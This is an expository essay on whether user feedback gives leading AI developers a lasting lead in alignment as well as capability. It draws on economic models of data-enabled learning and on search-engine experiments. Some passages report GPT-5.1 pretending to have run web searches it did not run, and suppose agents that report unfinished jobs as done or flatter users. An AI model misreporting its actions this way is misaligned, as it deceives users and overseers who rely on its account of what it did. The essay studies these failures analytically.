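# Whether feedback from users gives leading AI firms a lasting advantage in alignment as well as capability

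## What developers learn when people use their systems

Deployment feedback is the information a developer gains from people using its AI system. It includes users' ratings, conversations and complaints, as well as logs of what the system did for them. Firms with more users gather more of this information. Economists studying search engines, maps and thermostats have long asked whether this keeps popular firms ahead in capability, meaning how well a product does the tasks people set it. The question is newer for alignment, the degree to which a system does what its developers and users intend and avoids what they would object to. A firm might hold a lasting lead in one but not the other.

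GPT-5.1, one of the models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, showed a small alignment failure. It sometimes used its web browser tool as a calculator and then behaved as if it had run a search. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) call this "calculator hacking" in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. It is misbehaviour because OpenAI did not intend it and would want to prevent it.

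The user probably could not have noticed, having seen a plausible answer and, if the sum was right, having no reason to doubt how the model had reached it. Rival firms saw none of the exchange. OpenAI had a record of what the model had sent to the browser, as well as the model's raw written reasoning, which the public cannot read, but it could learn from these only if someone there checked them.

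### The kinds of deployment feedback

The kinds of feedback differ mainly in how much of a failure they let the developer see.

| Kind | What it can reveal about capability | What it can reveal about misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings (thumbs up or down) | Which answers people find useful | Faults that the user noticed and minded |
| Edits and retries | Where a first answer fell short, and often what the user wanted instead | Instructions that the system ignored |
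| Full conversations | What people ask for, and at which step the system loses the thread | Flattery, contradictions or harmful advice, even where the user never objected |
| Tool logs | Whether the system picks the right tool and finishes the job | Gaps between what the system did and what it told the user it had done |
| Abuse reports | Little, apart from what a determined user can get the system to do | Requests that the system should have refused |
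| Complaints | Faults bad enough for someone to write in about | Harm that appears only after the conversation has ended |

Ratings are the easiest feedback to collect, but on their own they are a poor guide to misbehaviour because users can mark down only the faults they notice. A user could well have given the pretended search a thumbs up. Developers usually have more than the rating to go on, however. When a ChatGPT user clicks thumbs up or thumbs down, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation, according to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*. Anthropic, the maker of the assistant Claude, stores the whole rated conversation for up to five years, according to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*. Developers can then use ratings to find conversations that may be worth reading. Retries are also ambiguous, since the user may have found the first answer wrong or may simply have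 wanted a second version.

Developers can record conversations and tool use in detail. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, for example, lists prompts and uploaded files, the answers, "model thinking steps", interaction logs, crash reports, and material from the apps and web pages that Gemini, Google's assistant, handles for the user. Human reviewers read some of the chats. They judge whether an answer was low-quality, inaccurate or harmful and suggest a better one. Google uses the suggestions to improve how its models respond.

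Developers also learn from conversations in bulk. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) used a classifier to sort messages from a 0.1% sample of recent sign-ups into 53 categories. Six months after joining, people had tried about twice as many kinds of task as in their first four weeks. More than half of active users now write mainly in a language other than English. These counts are good evidence of demand, and so of where a more capable model would be valuable. They are nearly useless as evidence of misbehaviour, because the classifier sorts messages by task and does not check whether the answers were honest.

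### Learning from one user and learning from all of them

Economists call it data-enabled learning when a firm uses data from its customers to improve its product. Mobileye, for example, uses data from the miles its customers drive to make its collision warnings more accurate. If the improvement attracts more customers, whose data improves the product again, the firm has a data network effect. TikTok's recommendations get better with use, which draws in more viewers, who supply more data. An incumbent is a firm that already has many users and their data, as Nest did in smart thermostats, and an entrant is a rival that starts with few.

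These examples come from *Is knowledge power?*, by the economists Hagiu and Wright, who use "data-enabled learning" for the whole loop. The improvement is worth separating from the loop, because a firm can learn a lot from its users about how its system misbehaves without attracting new users as a result.

Hagiu and Wright distinguish across-user learning from within-user learning. In across-user learning, what a firm learns from one customer helps all the others, as when each driver on the navigation app Waze improves everyone's traffic predictions. In within-user learning it helps only that customer, as when a thermostat learns one household's schedule. ChatGPT does both, and OpenAI provides separate controls for each. Memory adapts the assistant to one person, while a setting named "Improve the model for everyone" lets the company train on that person's chats. Within-user learning makes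 it harder for existing customers to leave, but doesn't help a firm compete for new ones. Its use in alignment is similarly limited. An assistant can remember that one user dislikes flattery, but stopping a model from claiming searches it never ran takes across-user learning, because the fault is in the model that all users share.

### Who sees what

ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users in late February 2026, according to Malik's *ChatGPT reaches 900M weekly active users* (2026). By the start of November it had 1.2 billion, according to Big Technology's *OpenAI* (2026), which cites Adam Fry, the head of the consumer product. Google reported in August that the Gemini app had more than 1 billion monthly users (*More than 1 billion people are using the Gemini app every month*, 2026). The two firms' counts are not comparable because Google's includes people who opened Gemini only once in a month.

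Web traffic gives a rough comparison of how much people use each firm's systems. *Gemini破10億 流量仍不及對手一半* (林, 2026) cites October estimates from the analytics firm Similarweb that put ChatGPT at 55.7% of visits to generative AI sites, Gemini at 24.2% and Claude at 11.5%. These shares exclude phone apps, and therefore much of Gemini's use on Android. They also exclude the AI Mode in Google's search engine, which has more than a billion monthly users of its own. Claude's share had risen fivefold from 2.3% a year earlier, which shows that a firm can grow from a small share of consumer traffic, though it does not prove that user data is unimportant.

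The number of users is a poor measure of how much data a developer is allowed to learn from. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025) compared the policies of six chatbot developers and found that all six trained on their users' chats. The default settings vary. OpenAI leaves training switched on for personal accounts on its Free, Plus and Pro plans. Google trains on Gemini chats while the Keep Activity setting is on, which is the default according to Terms.Law (2026), an automated assessment of privacy terms. Anthropic says it uses chats if the user chooses to allow it, whereas *User Privacy and Large Language Models* and *Position* (2025) both class the arrangement as opt-out since autumn 2025. The difference matters because many people never change a default setting.

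Storage periods also differ. Google deletes Gemini activity after 18 months unless the user picks another period, but keeps chats for up to three years if a human has reviewed them. Anthropic keeps chats for five years if the user allows training. It keeps them for 30 days if the user opts out, according to *Position*.

These production records, the stored conversations and action logs from real use, have large gaps. By default, OpenAI does not train on data from its business, education and healthcare workspaces, or from the API, which other firms use to build products on its models. *The Work Now Within Reach*, by OpenAI's finance chief (Friar, 2026), reports 2.5 million business customers, so this excludes a lot of work. Neither OpenAI nor Google trains on temporary chats. By default, Google also excludes audio, live video and shared screens, although 63% of Gemini's users now talk to it.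 Anthropic excludes the raw content of connected services such as Google Drive, unless someone has copied it into the chat. A reviewer may therefore have Claude's summary of a document but not the document itself, and be unable to tell whether the summary was faithful.

Firms may still see chats that users have excluded from training. OpenAI may keep temporary chats for up to 30 days for safety purposes. Google's reviewers may look at chats to protect users and the public even when Keep Activity is off. Anthropic may use conversations flagged for safety review, including to train its safeguards models, whatever setting the user has chosen. During sessions in Daybreak, a programme for sensitive security work, OpenAI may use what people type to improve its models even if they have turned training off, in order to strengthen safeguards against cyber misuse. Privacy settings therefore limit what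 an incumbent learns about ordinary use more than what it learns about abuse. Because these exceptions exist largely to catch people who break the rules, they are little help with a failure like the pretended search, where the user had done nothing wrong.

Even at OpenAI, the firm with the most users, filtering limited the conversations that Williams and colleagues could study. They analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations, all from people who let OpenAI use their data for improvement. They excluded temporary chats, Enterprise and API traffic, and Codex, the company's coding agent. For technical reasons, they also dropped every conversation with a file attached. To study coding agents, which can take hundreds of actions in one job, they turned to roughly 120,000 records of OpenAI's own employees at work. A new entrant could collect similar records from its own employees, though it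 would have fewer of them.

A developer that publishes its model for download may see almost nothing of how people use it. Whoever downloads the model runs it on their own machines or a rented server, and the prompts, answers and tool logs stay there unless somebody sends them back. The developer can still learn from its own app, if it runs one, and from whatever users report in public. The amount of use that developers can't see is probably growing. Many businesses are turning to cheaper models to hold down costs, including open ones from China, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). When work moves from OpenAI's or Anthropic's models to a downloaded copy, those firms stop seeing it, and the firm that made the replacement doesn't see it either.

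### Three claims that need separate evidence

In *Building abundant intelligence* (2026), OpenAI wrote of product use and feedback, "The scale of that learning matters." Users who share their content help improve the models' "general capabilities and safety", according to the company's *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Malik quotes OpenAI as promising "stronger safety" among the things that improve as usage grows. Such remarks combine three claims, each of which could be true even if the next is false: that the leading firm has more information, that this information makes its systems better aligned, and that the resulting lead lasts.

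Having more users does not by itself give the leading firm more information, though this is the easiest part of the argument to grant. The extra use must produce more records that the firm is allowed to keep and read. Those records must cover work in which failures do damage, and the additional ones must contain something new, because the thousandth report of the same fault adds very little. A smaller firm whose customers let it study their long coding jobs could know more about how agents fail than a larger firm with a large volume of casual chat.

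Information from users makes systems better aligned only if several further conditions are met. The failure must be visible in the records, and a person or a grading program must recognise it as a failure. The firm then needs a remedy that works without causing another fault. It must also want to apply that remedy, and it may not want to if users enjoy the behaviour or the remedy would reduce sales. Ratings are a particular worry because they measure what pleased users, and a system that only pretends to have run a search can still please them. Useful evidence would compare whether misbehaviour falls faster at firms with more feedback than at similar firms with less. A company's statement that its product gets safer as it grows doesn't provide that comparison.

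The lead will last only if rivals cannot get the same knowledge another way. Hagiu and Wright argue that customer data gives a firm a strong position only if the data's value is high and lasting, there are few substitutes, and others cannot easily copy the improvements. Knowledge of misbehaviour seems fairly easy to copy. A developer can describe a failure in a sentence, and now that OpenAI has published its account of calculator hacking, others can search their own logs for it. It may be much harder to copy knowledge of how often the failure occurs and how to train it away.

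A firm might also stay ahead for reasons that have little to do with feedback. Friar argues that OpenAI's advantages "compound", but attributes this mostly to better models, cheaper computing and the revenue that pays for both, with customers' needs guiding research. If money explains most of the lead, giving an entrant all of the incumbent's records would do little to help it catch up.

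## When learning from customers keeps a leader ahead

An incumbent's data gives it a lasting lead only if an entrant with a somewhat better product would still fail to win the incumbent's customers. In *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage*, Hagiu and Wright (2020) worked out how much better the entrant's product would have to be. They published the model under the same title in the RAND Journal of Economics in 2023.

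### How an entrant can win

Two firms, an incumbent and an entrant, compete over an endless series of periods. Each firm's product has a stand-alone value, which is its worth to customers without anything the firm has learned from them. Learning adds to this value, and the firm's learning curve shows how much it adds for each number of periods the firm has already served the market. The curve never falls, and it stops rising at a ceiling, beyond which more customer data doesn't improve the product.

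In each period both firms set a price, and all the customers buy from whichever firm offers them more for their money, so the winner gets all of that period's data. Customers look only at the current period, since they can switch freely in the next one, but the firms think ahead. A firm with a lot to learn may sell below cost for a while to get the data. Hagiu and Wright call this a subsidy. The largest subsidy a firm will offer is the difference between its future profits if it wins now and if it loses now.

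They solve the model backwards, starting from the point where both firms have learned all they can. According to their Proposition 1, the entrant wins now and in every later period if

s′ + L′ ≥ s + L

and otherwise the incumbent wins every time. Here s′ is the stand-alone value of the entrant's product and s is that of the incumbent's. L′ and L are what each firm's learning would be worth to customers if that firm served all of them from now on. For a firm that has already served the market for N periods,

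L = (1 − δ) × [f(N) + δf(N + 1) + δ²f(N + 2) + …]

where f(N) is the value that learning adds after N periods of customers. The discount factor δ lies between 0 and 1 and is the weight of the next period relative to this one, so value that arrives later counts for less. Multiplying by 1 − δ turns the sum into a weighted average, which puts L in the same units as the stand-alone value. Hagiu and Wright write the condition in a longer form, but the algebra is equivalent.

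Suppose δ is 0.9 and learning adds 1 to a product's value once it is complete, after three periods. The incumbent has finished learning, so its L is 1. The entrant starts with no data. If its learning curve is a straight line, learning adds nothing in its first period, a third in the second, two thirds in the third and 1 from then on. Its L′ is therefore about 0.81, and it wins if its stand-alone product is better by about 0.19.

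That edge is small for a firm that starts 1 behind on learning, but it is enough because the entrant can subsidize its early sales and recover the losses later. An entrant whose product is better by 0.2 is still 0.8 behind overall in the first period, so it must sell at 0.8 below cost to match an incumbent that sells at cost. It loses 0.47 in the second period and 0.13 in the third. From the fourth period on, it is 0.2 ahead and can charge 0.2 above cost. Discounted to the start, the losses total about 1.33 and the profits about 1.46, so entry is profitable. With an edge of only 0.15, the losses would be 1.46 and the profits 1.09, so the incumbent would keep the market.

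The answer also depends on when the learning happens. The table shows the edge an entrant with no data needs against incumbents with different head starts, under three learning curves that all end at 1.

| Incumbent's head start | Most learning comes early (0.8, 0.95, 1) | Learning is linear (0.33, 0.67, 1) | All learning comes in the last period (0, 0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One period | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
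| Two periods | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Three periods (finished) | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.27 |

Once an incumbent has learned all it can from its customers, late learning protects it more than twice as well as early learning does. When most of the value comes early, an entrant gains four fifths of it from its first period of customers and has to fund only a short spell of losses. When all the value comes at the end, the entrant must subsidise customers for three periods before it gains anything. Early learning gives better protection to an incumbent that is only one period ahead, because with late learning that incumbent has not yet gained anything from its data either.

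An entrant with less data and a product that starts out no better can also win if it can eventually learn more. In the linear case, if the stand-alone products are equal and the incumbent has nothing left to learn, the entrant wins when its learning ceiling is at least 1.23, compared with 1 for the incumbent. With a ceiling of 1.5, it could win even if its product started out 0.22 worse. A better algorithm could raise the ceiling by getting more out of the same customers.

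These results depend heavily on the entrant's ability to pay for its losses. With a δ of 0.5, as for a start-up whose backers want profits soon, the edge needed against a finished incumbent rises to between 0.56 and 0.88. Hagiu and Wright point out that if both products had to be free, there could be no subsidies. Customers would then compare the products as they are today, and the entrant would need an edge of 1, whatever the shape of the curve. This matters for chatbots because many people use them without paying. A firm cannot easily undercut a price of zero, though it can still spend money on its free users, for example by giving them a better model than they would otherwise get.

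Customers' expectations can also raise the barrier. If a product improves while people are using it, as a chatbot can, each customer has a reason to choose the product they expect others to choose. In the linear example, the entrant needs an edge of 0.10 if customers settle on whichever product is best for them all, but 0.19 if they all expect one another to stay with the incumbent. In *Data-enabled learning*, a later policy article, Hagiu and Wright doubt that such expectations matter much in practice. Users can see that their friends are on a social network, but they seldom know that other people's data is improving a product, so they tend to judge the product by what it does now.

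### Models in which a small lead grows

Prüfer and Schottmüller (2021), in *Competing with Big Data*, reached a gloomier result for entrants. In their model two firms take turns to invest in quality, and customers move towards the better product. Improving quality by an amount x costs a firm

γx²/2 + αx(1 − D)

where D is the firm's market share in the previous period, γ is how hard innovation is in general and α is how much user data helps. A firm that served the whole market escapes the second term entirely. One with a 40% share pays 0.6αx. The larger firm can therefore improve more cheaply, which wins it more customers, which makes the next improvement cheaper still.

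Almost any initial difference in quality grows in this way until one firm dominates the market, which economists call tipping. Innovation then nearly stops. The trailing firm gives up because the leader could match any improvement at lower cost, and the leader, no longer threatened, saves its money. If product quality decays over time, the leader keeps investing, but only a little. An entrant with the same technology as the incumbent would need more than half the market immediately after its first investment, and even an entrant with better technology may stay out.

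A head start also gave a large advantage in the simulations in *Competing Bandits* (Aridor, Mansour and colleagues, 2020). Two firms learn by trial and error which of ten actions users like best, a task known as a multi-armed bandit problem. Users arrive one at a time and choose the firm with the better average result for its last 100 users. Each firm learns only from the users who choose it. In one set of runs, the incumbent had 200 users to itself before the entrant arrived, and the two then competed for 2,000 more. When both firms used the best of the three available learning methods, the entrant got 0.3% of the users. Without a head start, they would have split the market evenly.

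The head start gave the incumbent both data and a reputation, and Aridor and colleagues tested each separately. When the incumbent kept only its early data, an entrant that used the same good method got 1% of the users. When the incumbent kept only its early reputation, that entrant got 2%, so either advantage alone was enough to almost shut it out. An entrant that never experimented, and always took the action that looked best so far, did better against the same incumbent. It got 15% when the incumbent had only the data and 34% when it had only the reputation, so the data was the greater obstacle in that match-up.

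Here too, a firm that is slightly behind loses nearly every new user, learns almost nothing, and falls further behind. But the effect on innovation differs from the one in Prüfer and Schottmüller's model. A firm with a head start had good reason to adopt the best learning method, because it could experiment before users had anywhere else to go. Firms that started at the same time often did best by not experimenting, because users left while the firms were trying out bad options.

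Three assumptions account for most of the disagreement with Hagiu and Wright, and the first is about price. In Hagiu and Wright's model, an entrant can sell below cost to attract customers and learn from them. In the other two models, firms don't set prices, so an entrant with a lower-quality product has no way to attract the customers it needs to learn from.

Whether a leader stays ahead also depends on whether there is a limit to what it can learn. In Hagiu and Wright's model, the incumbent eventually stops improving, so a follower that keeps getting customers will catch up. Prüfer and Schottmüller put no upper limit on quality, so data makes the next improvement cheaper however good the product already is. They acknowledge that with a limit, the smaller firm could catch up as the leader approached it, as long as some customers still preferred the smaller firm.

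The harshest results in *Competing Bandits* also depend on all users choosing the firm with the better recent record. A small share of users who choose differently can be enough to keep a firm that learns well in the market. Aridor and colleagues ran a version with no head start in which a tenth of users chose at random. The firm with the best learning method, competing against one that never experimented, had 43% of the market after 2,000 users and 76% after 10,000. Without the random users, its share stayed at about 30%.

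In all three models, customers want roughly the same thing. *Competing AI* (Ginart, Zhang and Kwon, 2021) drops this assumption. In one experiment, four prediction programs competed for users on a dataset of five hand postures. When users were likely to pick a program that got their own case right, each program's small lead on one or two postures grew until it recognised those well and did badly on the rest. Similarly, a developer whose users are mostly programmers could come to know the most about how coding agents fail but little about what goes wrong in conversations with lonely teenagers.

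The market for AI systems has features of each economic model. Businesses pay for what they use, and many are moving to cheaper AI models, so an entrant can win them by charging less. Free chatbots are closer to the economic models without prices. The market as a whole does not appear to have tipped. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) reports that developers have converged in performance while keeping distinct strengths, that the frontier has become more crowded, and that usage is spread over many AI models. The usage figures come only from OpenRouter, which offers models from many developers and whose customers are presumably keener than most to shop around. Claude's share of web visits rose fivefold within a year, which is better evidence that ordinary users can still be won.

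### Seven conditions, applied to alignment

In *Is knowledge power?*, Hagiu and Wright turn their theory into seven conditions that decide whether customer data gives a firm a lasting advantage.

| What a lasting advantage requires | Hagiu and Wright's examples |
|---|---|
| Learning adds a lot to the value of the product | People use TikTok for its recommendations, but few buy a television for its viewing suggestions |
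| More data keeps helping | A thermostat soon learns when a household wants heat, which let Nest's rivals catch up |
| Data stays useful | Rare events, such as a dust storm for a self-driving car, keep data valuable for longer |
| Rivals do not have more left to learn | An entrant with a better algorithm can afford larger subsidies, because each customer teaches it more |
| Rivals cannot copy the improvements | Anyone can imitate a visible software feature, but not the way a firm assigns its call-centre staff |
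| There is no good substitute for the data | Makers of spam filters can buy user data cheaply |
| Learning from one customer helps the others | Traffic predictions improve for every driver, whereas a thermostat learns about one home |

Hagiu and Wright do not discuss alignment, so applying these conditions to it is a matter of inference.

How much alignment adds to a product's value depends on what the product is for. Someone who uses a chatbot to plan dinners probably cares as little about alignment as a television buyer does about viewing suggestions. A company that gives an agent access to its accounts has far more to lose, and might choose a supplier for its alignment alone.

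It is harder to judge whether more data keeps helping, because the answer differs for common and rare faults. A developer needs few users to find a habit that appears in one conversation in a hundred, but serious failures of agents may be much rarer. Hagiu and Wright describe a similar pattern in Mobileye's driver assistance system, which reaches 90% accuracy after a moderate number of miles but needs many more to reach 99%, let alone 99.99%. Most of the value lies in those last steps, since lives depend on them. If customers will leave an agent unsupervised only once its serious failures are very rare, the value of learning about misbehaviour also comes late. In the worked example, that was the case in which an incumbent that had finished learning was best protected. But no developer has finished learning how its systems misbehave, so a leader is in the position of the incumbent with a one-period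 head start.

Records of misbehaviour also become less useful over time, though the requests in them stay relevant longer than the responses. People will go on making similar requests for years, but the developer will soon replace the model that responded, and the next model may misbehave in different ways. GPT-5.1's use of the browser as a calculator is weak evidence of what a successor will do when it has a proper calculator and access to the user's bank. Hagiu and Wright give a close parallel from x.ai, a start-up with an agent that arranged meetings by email. Its founder, Dennis Mortensen, was not worried by Google's huge stores of email and calendar data, because they contained no examples of an agent negotiating with a person. An archive of chats is likewise a poor guide to how agents with new powers will behave, so the incumbent would need a continuing flow of users as well as a large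 stock of old records.

Entrants may have more scope for future learning. An entrant with a better way of spotting dishonest answers in its logs would learn more from each conversation than the incumbent does, and in Hagiu and Wright's model this can outweigh a late start. Privacy rules have the opposite effect. Hagiu and Wright note that when customers can more easily withhold their data, a firm that has already learned from them is slowed less than one that still has to. An opt-out from training that applies equally to every firm could therefore help the incumbent.

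Firms can get feedback from sources other than customers, including paid testers and their own employees. These sources weaken a leader's advantage most for faults that a tester would think to look for.

Alignment seems to meet the condition on across-user learning, but business use complicates this. Hagiu (2024), in *Feedback loops and competitive advantage*, observed that a company's customised version of a chatbot improves with the company's use without improving the general model. What is learned from use may also go to a firm other than the model's developer. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) distinguishes the developers of models from the deployers that build products on them, such as Cursor, which combines models from several developers. Feedback from use helps the deployer test and adapt the models it has chosen. Cursor may learn how an agent fails on real programming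 work before the developer of the underlying model does, and can keep some of that knowledge if it switches models.

A leader also has to learn from the feedback it collects. Hagiu calls a feedback loop naturally strong if use reveals clear signals and the product can learn from them automatically, as Google's search engine does. Misbehaviour that fools the user gives no such signal. Finding it takes graders and staff, so an incumbent with many users and a small safety team could learn less than a rival that has fewer users but searches harder for misbehaviour.

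### Whether better alignment wins customers

The condition on copying is a problem for alignment because rivals can often notice the same improvements that customers do. Suppose a developer trains its model to admit when it is unsure. Customers may like this, but a rival can ask the model the same questions and train its own model to answer the same way. Suppose instead that the developer stops its model from pretending to have run a search. If the model's answers were already correct, neither rivals nor customers would notice the change, so rivals couldn't copy it, but customers would have no reason to pay for it.

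An improvement supports a lasting lead when customers notice the results but competitors cannot see the method behind them. In Hagiu and Wright's call centre example, callers notice the better service, but competitors cannot see how the firm manages its staff. The nearest equivalent in AI is probably an agent that works for a business over many months. The customer might notice that the agent no longer reports unfinished jobs as done, but only the developer knows what training fixed the problem.

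Even such a customer would struggle to compare suppliers on their worst failures. If one agent destroys important files in one job out of 10,000 and another in one out of 20,000, a business that tried each on 1,000 jobs would most likely see no such failure from either. The developers, with millions of jobs in their logs, could easily tell the two rates apart. Unless they publish the figures or someone else tests the agents on a large scale, the safer agent won't attract more customers by being safer.

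If so, data from users improves the product, but the improvement does not attract more users. In the model, learning counts only to the extent that customers will pay for it. Suppose that learning how to prevent misbehaviour is worth 1 to everyone it affects, but customers would pay only 0.2 for it. The edge an entrant needs in the linear case then falls from 0.19 to 0.04. The incumbent still knows more about misbehaviour than the entrant, but that knowledge does little to protect its market.

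The learning curve in the model never falls, which makes sense for a firm that can ignore any lesson that would reduce its sales, such as how to stop flattering users who enjoy it. Hagiu and Wright's finding that the firm offering the most value wins, at least when customers' expectations do not prevent it, does not offer reassurance about alignment, because it counts only value to customers and leaves out the harm a system does to other people, such as the targets of a fraud it helped to write.

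Even without any of this, an incumbent could keep a lead in knowledge of misbehaviour because people who chose its systems for their capability would also bring it reports of misbehaviour. That lead would last only as long as the users stayed. If an entrant overtook the incumbent on capability, the newest failures would start to appear in the entrant's logs, and the incumbent's records would cover models that fewer and fewer people used.

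## Diminishing returns to data in search engines and online shops

Hagiu and Wright's model shows why the shape of a firm's learning curve matters, but they assumed that shape rather than measuring it. Search engines are a good place to measure it because they learn from use in a simple way. An engine records which links people click after typing a query, then uses those records to rank the links for the next person who types it. If returns diminish, meaning each further search improves the results less than the one before, an entrant could achieve most of a leader's quality with a fraction of the leader's data.

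### The Cliqz experiment

The cleanest test comes from Cliqz, a small search engine in Munich. In April 2020, shortly before announcing its closure, Cliqz answered the same queries with different amounts of user data, while keeping its algorithm and its index of web pages fixed. Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues (2025) report the experiment in *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?*. The queries came from a week of searches by German users of Cliqz's browser software, which recorded searches on any engine, including Google. The researchers sorted the queries into five groups by popularity and drew 1,000 at random from each.

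| Group | Share of distinct queries | Average searches per query that week | Share of all searches | Quality as Cliqz used more of its data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Top 0.2% | 72.1 | 11% | Levelled off at about 20% |
| 2 | Next 0.8% | 9.8 | 6% | Levelled off at about 20% |
| 3 | Next 4% | 3.2 | 10% | Levelled off at about 20% |
| 4 | Next 20% | 1.2 | 18% | Still rising at 100% |
| 5 | Last 75% | 1.0 | 56% | Still rising at 100% |

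Cliqz scaled down its click counts to produce results for each of these 5,000 queries at 12 levels of data, from 0.1% of its click records to all of them. If ten people had clicked a link after a given query, the algorithm used ten clicks at full data, five at 50%, one at 10% and none at 1%.

Two research assistants and more than 560 online workers in Germany then rated the results for 493 of the queries on a seven-point scale. On average, four raters judged each set of five links. They rated Cliqz's results at five of the data levels, along with Google's and Bing's, without knowing which engine had produced each set.

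With all its data, Cliqz roughly matched Google on popular queries. On rare queries, those in groups 4 and 5, it did much worse, whereas Google's results were only slightly worse than usual. These rare queries made up 74% of searches, so they account for most of the overall gap between the two engines. Klein and colleagues found the same pattern when they ignored the raters and counted how many of Cliqz's top five links were also in Google's. The overlap stopped growing at about 20% of the data for popular queries but was still growing at 100% for rare ones.

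The experiment supports the claim that more data on rare queries would have helped Cliqz, but it does not show that Cliqz would have matched Google if it had had Google's data. Klein and colleagues could remove data from Cliqz but not add any, and a curve that is still rising at 100% of Cliqz's data might flatten soon afterwards, well below Google's level. The direct comparison with Google does not settle the matter either, because the two engines also differed in their algorithms and indexes, and Google's algorithm may have been better at unfamiliar queries. Klein and colleagues acknowledge both points, yet they call data sharing a necessary condition for competition in search, which is a stronger claim than the experiment supports.

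Klein and colleagues may also overstate how sensitive rare queries are to lost data. They rounded the reduced counts down to whole numbers, so a link that only one person had clicked disappeared at every data level below 100%. In a random half of the records, about half of those links would have survived. Rare queries presumably have many such links, so the rounding probably exaggerated their sensitivity. Klein and colleagues consider their estimates conservative for other reasons, chiefly that an engine with less data would also have had a less well-trained algorithm. It is hard to say which effect is larger.

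### Why more data may add little

Google has long maintained that returns to data in search diminish quickly. *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) cites Hal Varian, for many years Google's chief economist, for this position. The argument rests on a standard statistical result that when a program estimates something from n examples, its error typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. If the error is 10 with 100 examples, it falls to 1 with 10,000 examples and to 0.1 with a million. The second increase takes a hundred times as much new data as the first but reduces the error by only 0.9, compared with 9.

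An entrant with 1% of the leader's data could therefore be nearly as accurate, provided that 1% is still a lot. This fits what Cliqz found for popular queries and also suggests why rare queries differ. The entrant would have about 10,000 examples of a query the leader has seen a million times, but probably none of a query the leader has seen 50 times.

Amazon's sales forecasts provide similar evidence from retail. *The Impact of Big Data on Firm Performance* (Bajari, Chernozhukov and colleagues, 2019) separates two ways an online shop can accumulate data, which are selling a product for longer and selling more products. Forecasts for a product improved as its sales history grew, with diminishing returns. Adding products to a category hardly helped, although in theory it should have. A large catalogue therefore gave Amazon little advantage in forecasting sales of any one item. In an earlier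 version of the paper, Bajari and colleagues (2018) also found that forecasts had improved over the years by more than the extra data could explain, which they attributed to new models and better technology.

Data also lose value as they age, which limits what an incumbent gains from a large archive. The economists Chiou and Tucker studied the effect of Yahoo and Microsoft cutting how long they kept data on individual searchers to 90 days. Users clicked on results as often as before, according to a summary in *The Value of External Data for Digital Platforms* (Lei, Chen and Sen, 2023), so the older records apparently added very little. But the change concerned data about individuals, and a search engine can delete records of who clicked a link while keeping a count of how many people did. The finding is therefore weak evidence about the value of old click counts like those Cliqz used.

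Old records are also of little use for queries that nobody has typed before. According to *Scale Effects in Web Search*, by He, Kannan and colleagues, Google reported in 2007 that 20–25% of the queries it received each day had not appeared in the previous month. Older logs would have contained some of those queries, but not one about that morning's news. How fast search data age depends on the query. The right result for someone looking for Facebook's home page stays the same for years, but for an election it may change within an hour. Where the right result changes that quickly, an entrant with some users today may do better than a former leader with none.

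### Giving Bing Google's data

Allcott and colleagues asked what would happen if Microsoft could use all of Google's click records in Bing. The answer depended on how much the data would improve Bing's results and how many people would switch as a result.

Allcott and colleagues based their first estimate on Bing's internal logs. They picked 43,991 search terms at random from those that Bing had not recorded for a year, and followed each for the next year. They measured quality by the click-through rate, here the share of searches in which the user clicked the top link. They counted only the changes in clicks that they could trace to Bing putting a different link at the top, because a simple comparison of early and later searches would also reflect differences between the people searching. Someone who hears about an event early may want to read about it, while someone who searches later may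 only want to check the date and never click.

By one estimate, each doubling of the number of searches for a term adds roughly half a percentage point to the click-through rate. Bing's average rate would rise from 23.5% to 24.8% if it had Google's data.

The second estimate comes from a field experiment with 2,354 desktop computer users. Allcott and colleagues paid some Google users to switch to Bing for two weeks. For part of this group, a browser extension reversed the order of Bing's results, which should have made them much less useful. These users gave Bing lower ratings, but its share of their searches fell by only 3.4 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance in a group of that size.

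When Allcott and colleagues combined the two estimates, they found that giving Bing Google's data would leave Google's share of the US desktop market at 88.9% and benefit each user by about one cent per year. Even if people had also known how good Bing was, the data would have added less than half a percentage point to Bing's share. People's unfamiliarity with Bing seemed to matter far more than its lack of data. Of the Google users who accepted $10 to try Bing for two weeks, 33% chose to keep using it when the payments stopped.

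The estimate of how people respond to quality is imprecise, since the results are also consistent with a fall of 9 points from reversing the links. Allcott and colleagues repeated the calculation with the largest response their data allowed, and sharing data still had a small effect compared with getting people to try Bing. They describe their estimate of returns to data as more speculative than the rest of their work. It comes entirely from new search terms, few of which become very popular, so they had to extrapolate to the most common queries. New terms are probably a good guide to rare queries, where Cliqz was weakest.

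### What a small improvement is worth

He and colleagues, most of whom worked at Microsoft, took a more favourable view of the value of data, based on similar evidence. They had logs of hundreds of billions of searches on two large engines. In the raw figures, common queries had much higher click-through rates than rare ones, but common queries may just be easier to answer. The researchers therefore picked thousands of queries that started out rare and then received between 1,000 and 2,000 clicks within a year. The click-through rate for these queries rose by about two percentage points over the first 1,000 clicks.

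They also checked whether the improvement had come from new web pages. At one engine, about 98% of clicks went to pages that had been available all along, so the engine had learned to rank existing pages better.

The measurements hardly conflict. Allcott and colleagues compared their curve with the earlier ones and found that between 300 and 1,900 searches, the implied gain is about 2 percentage points in He and colleagues' data and 1.5 in their own. The disagreement is mostly about whether a gain of that size matters. He and colleagues give the example of an entrant that satisfies 60% of searches from the start and competes with an incumbent at 70%. A gain of two or three points would close between a fifth and a third of that gap. They also concede that a major improvement in the algorithm could outweigh the whole advantage.

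In *Trade-Offs in Leveraging External Data Capabilities*, Lei, Chen and Sen (2026) measured what a smaller firm loses without help from the market leader. A Chinese technology company offered search suggestions as people typed, some of which came from the country's leading search engine. For 108 days, it withheld the leader's suggestions from a randomly chosen half of more than 2.3 million users. Those users clicked on suggestions 4.6% less often than the other half did.

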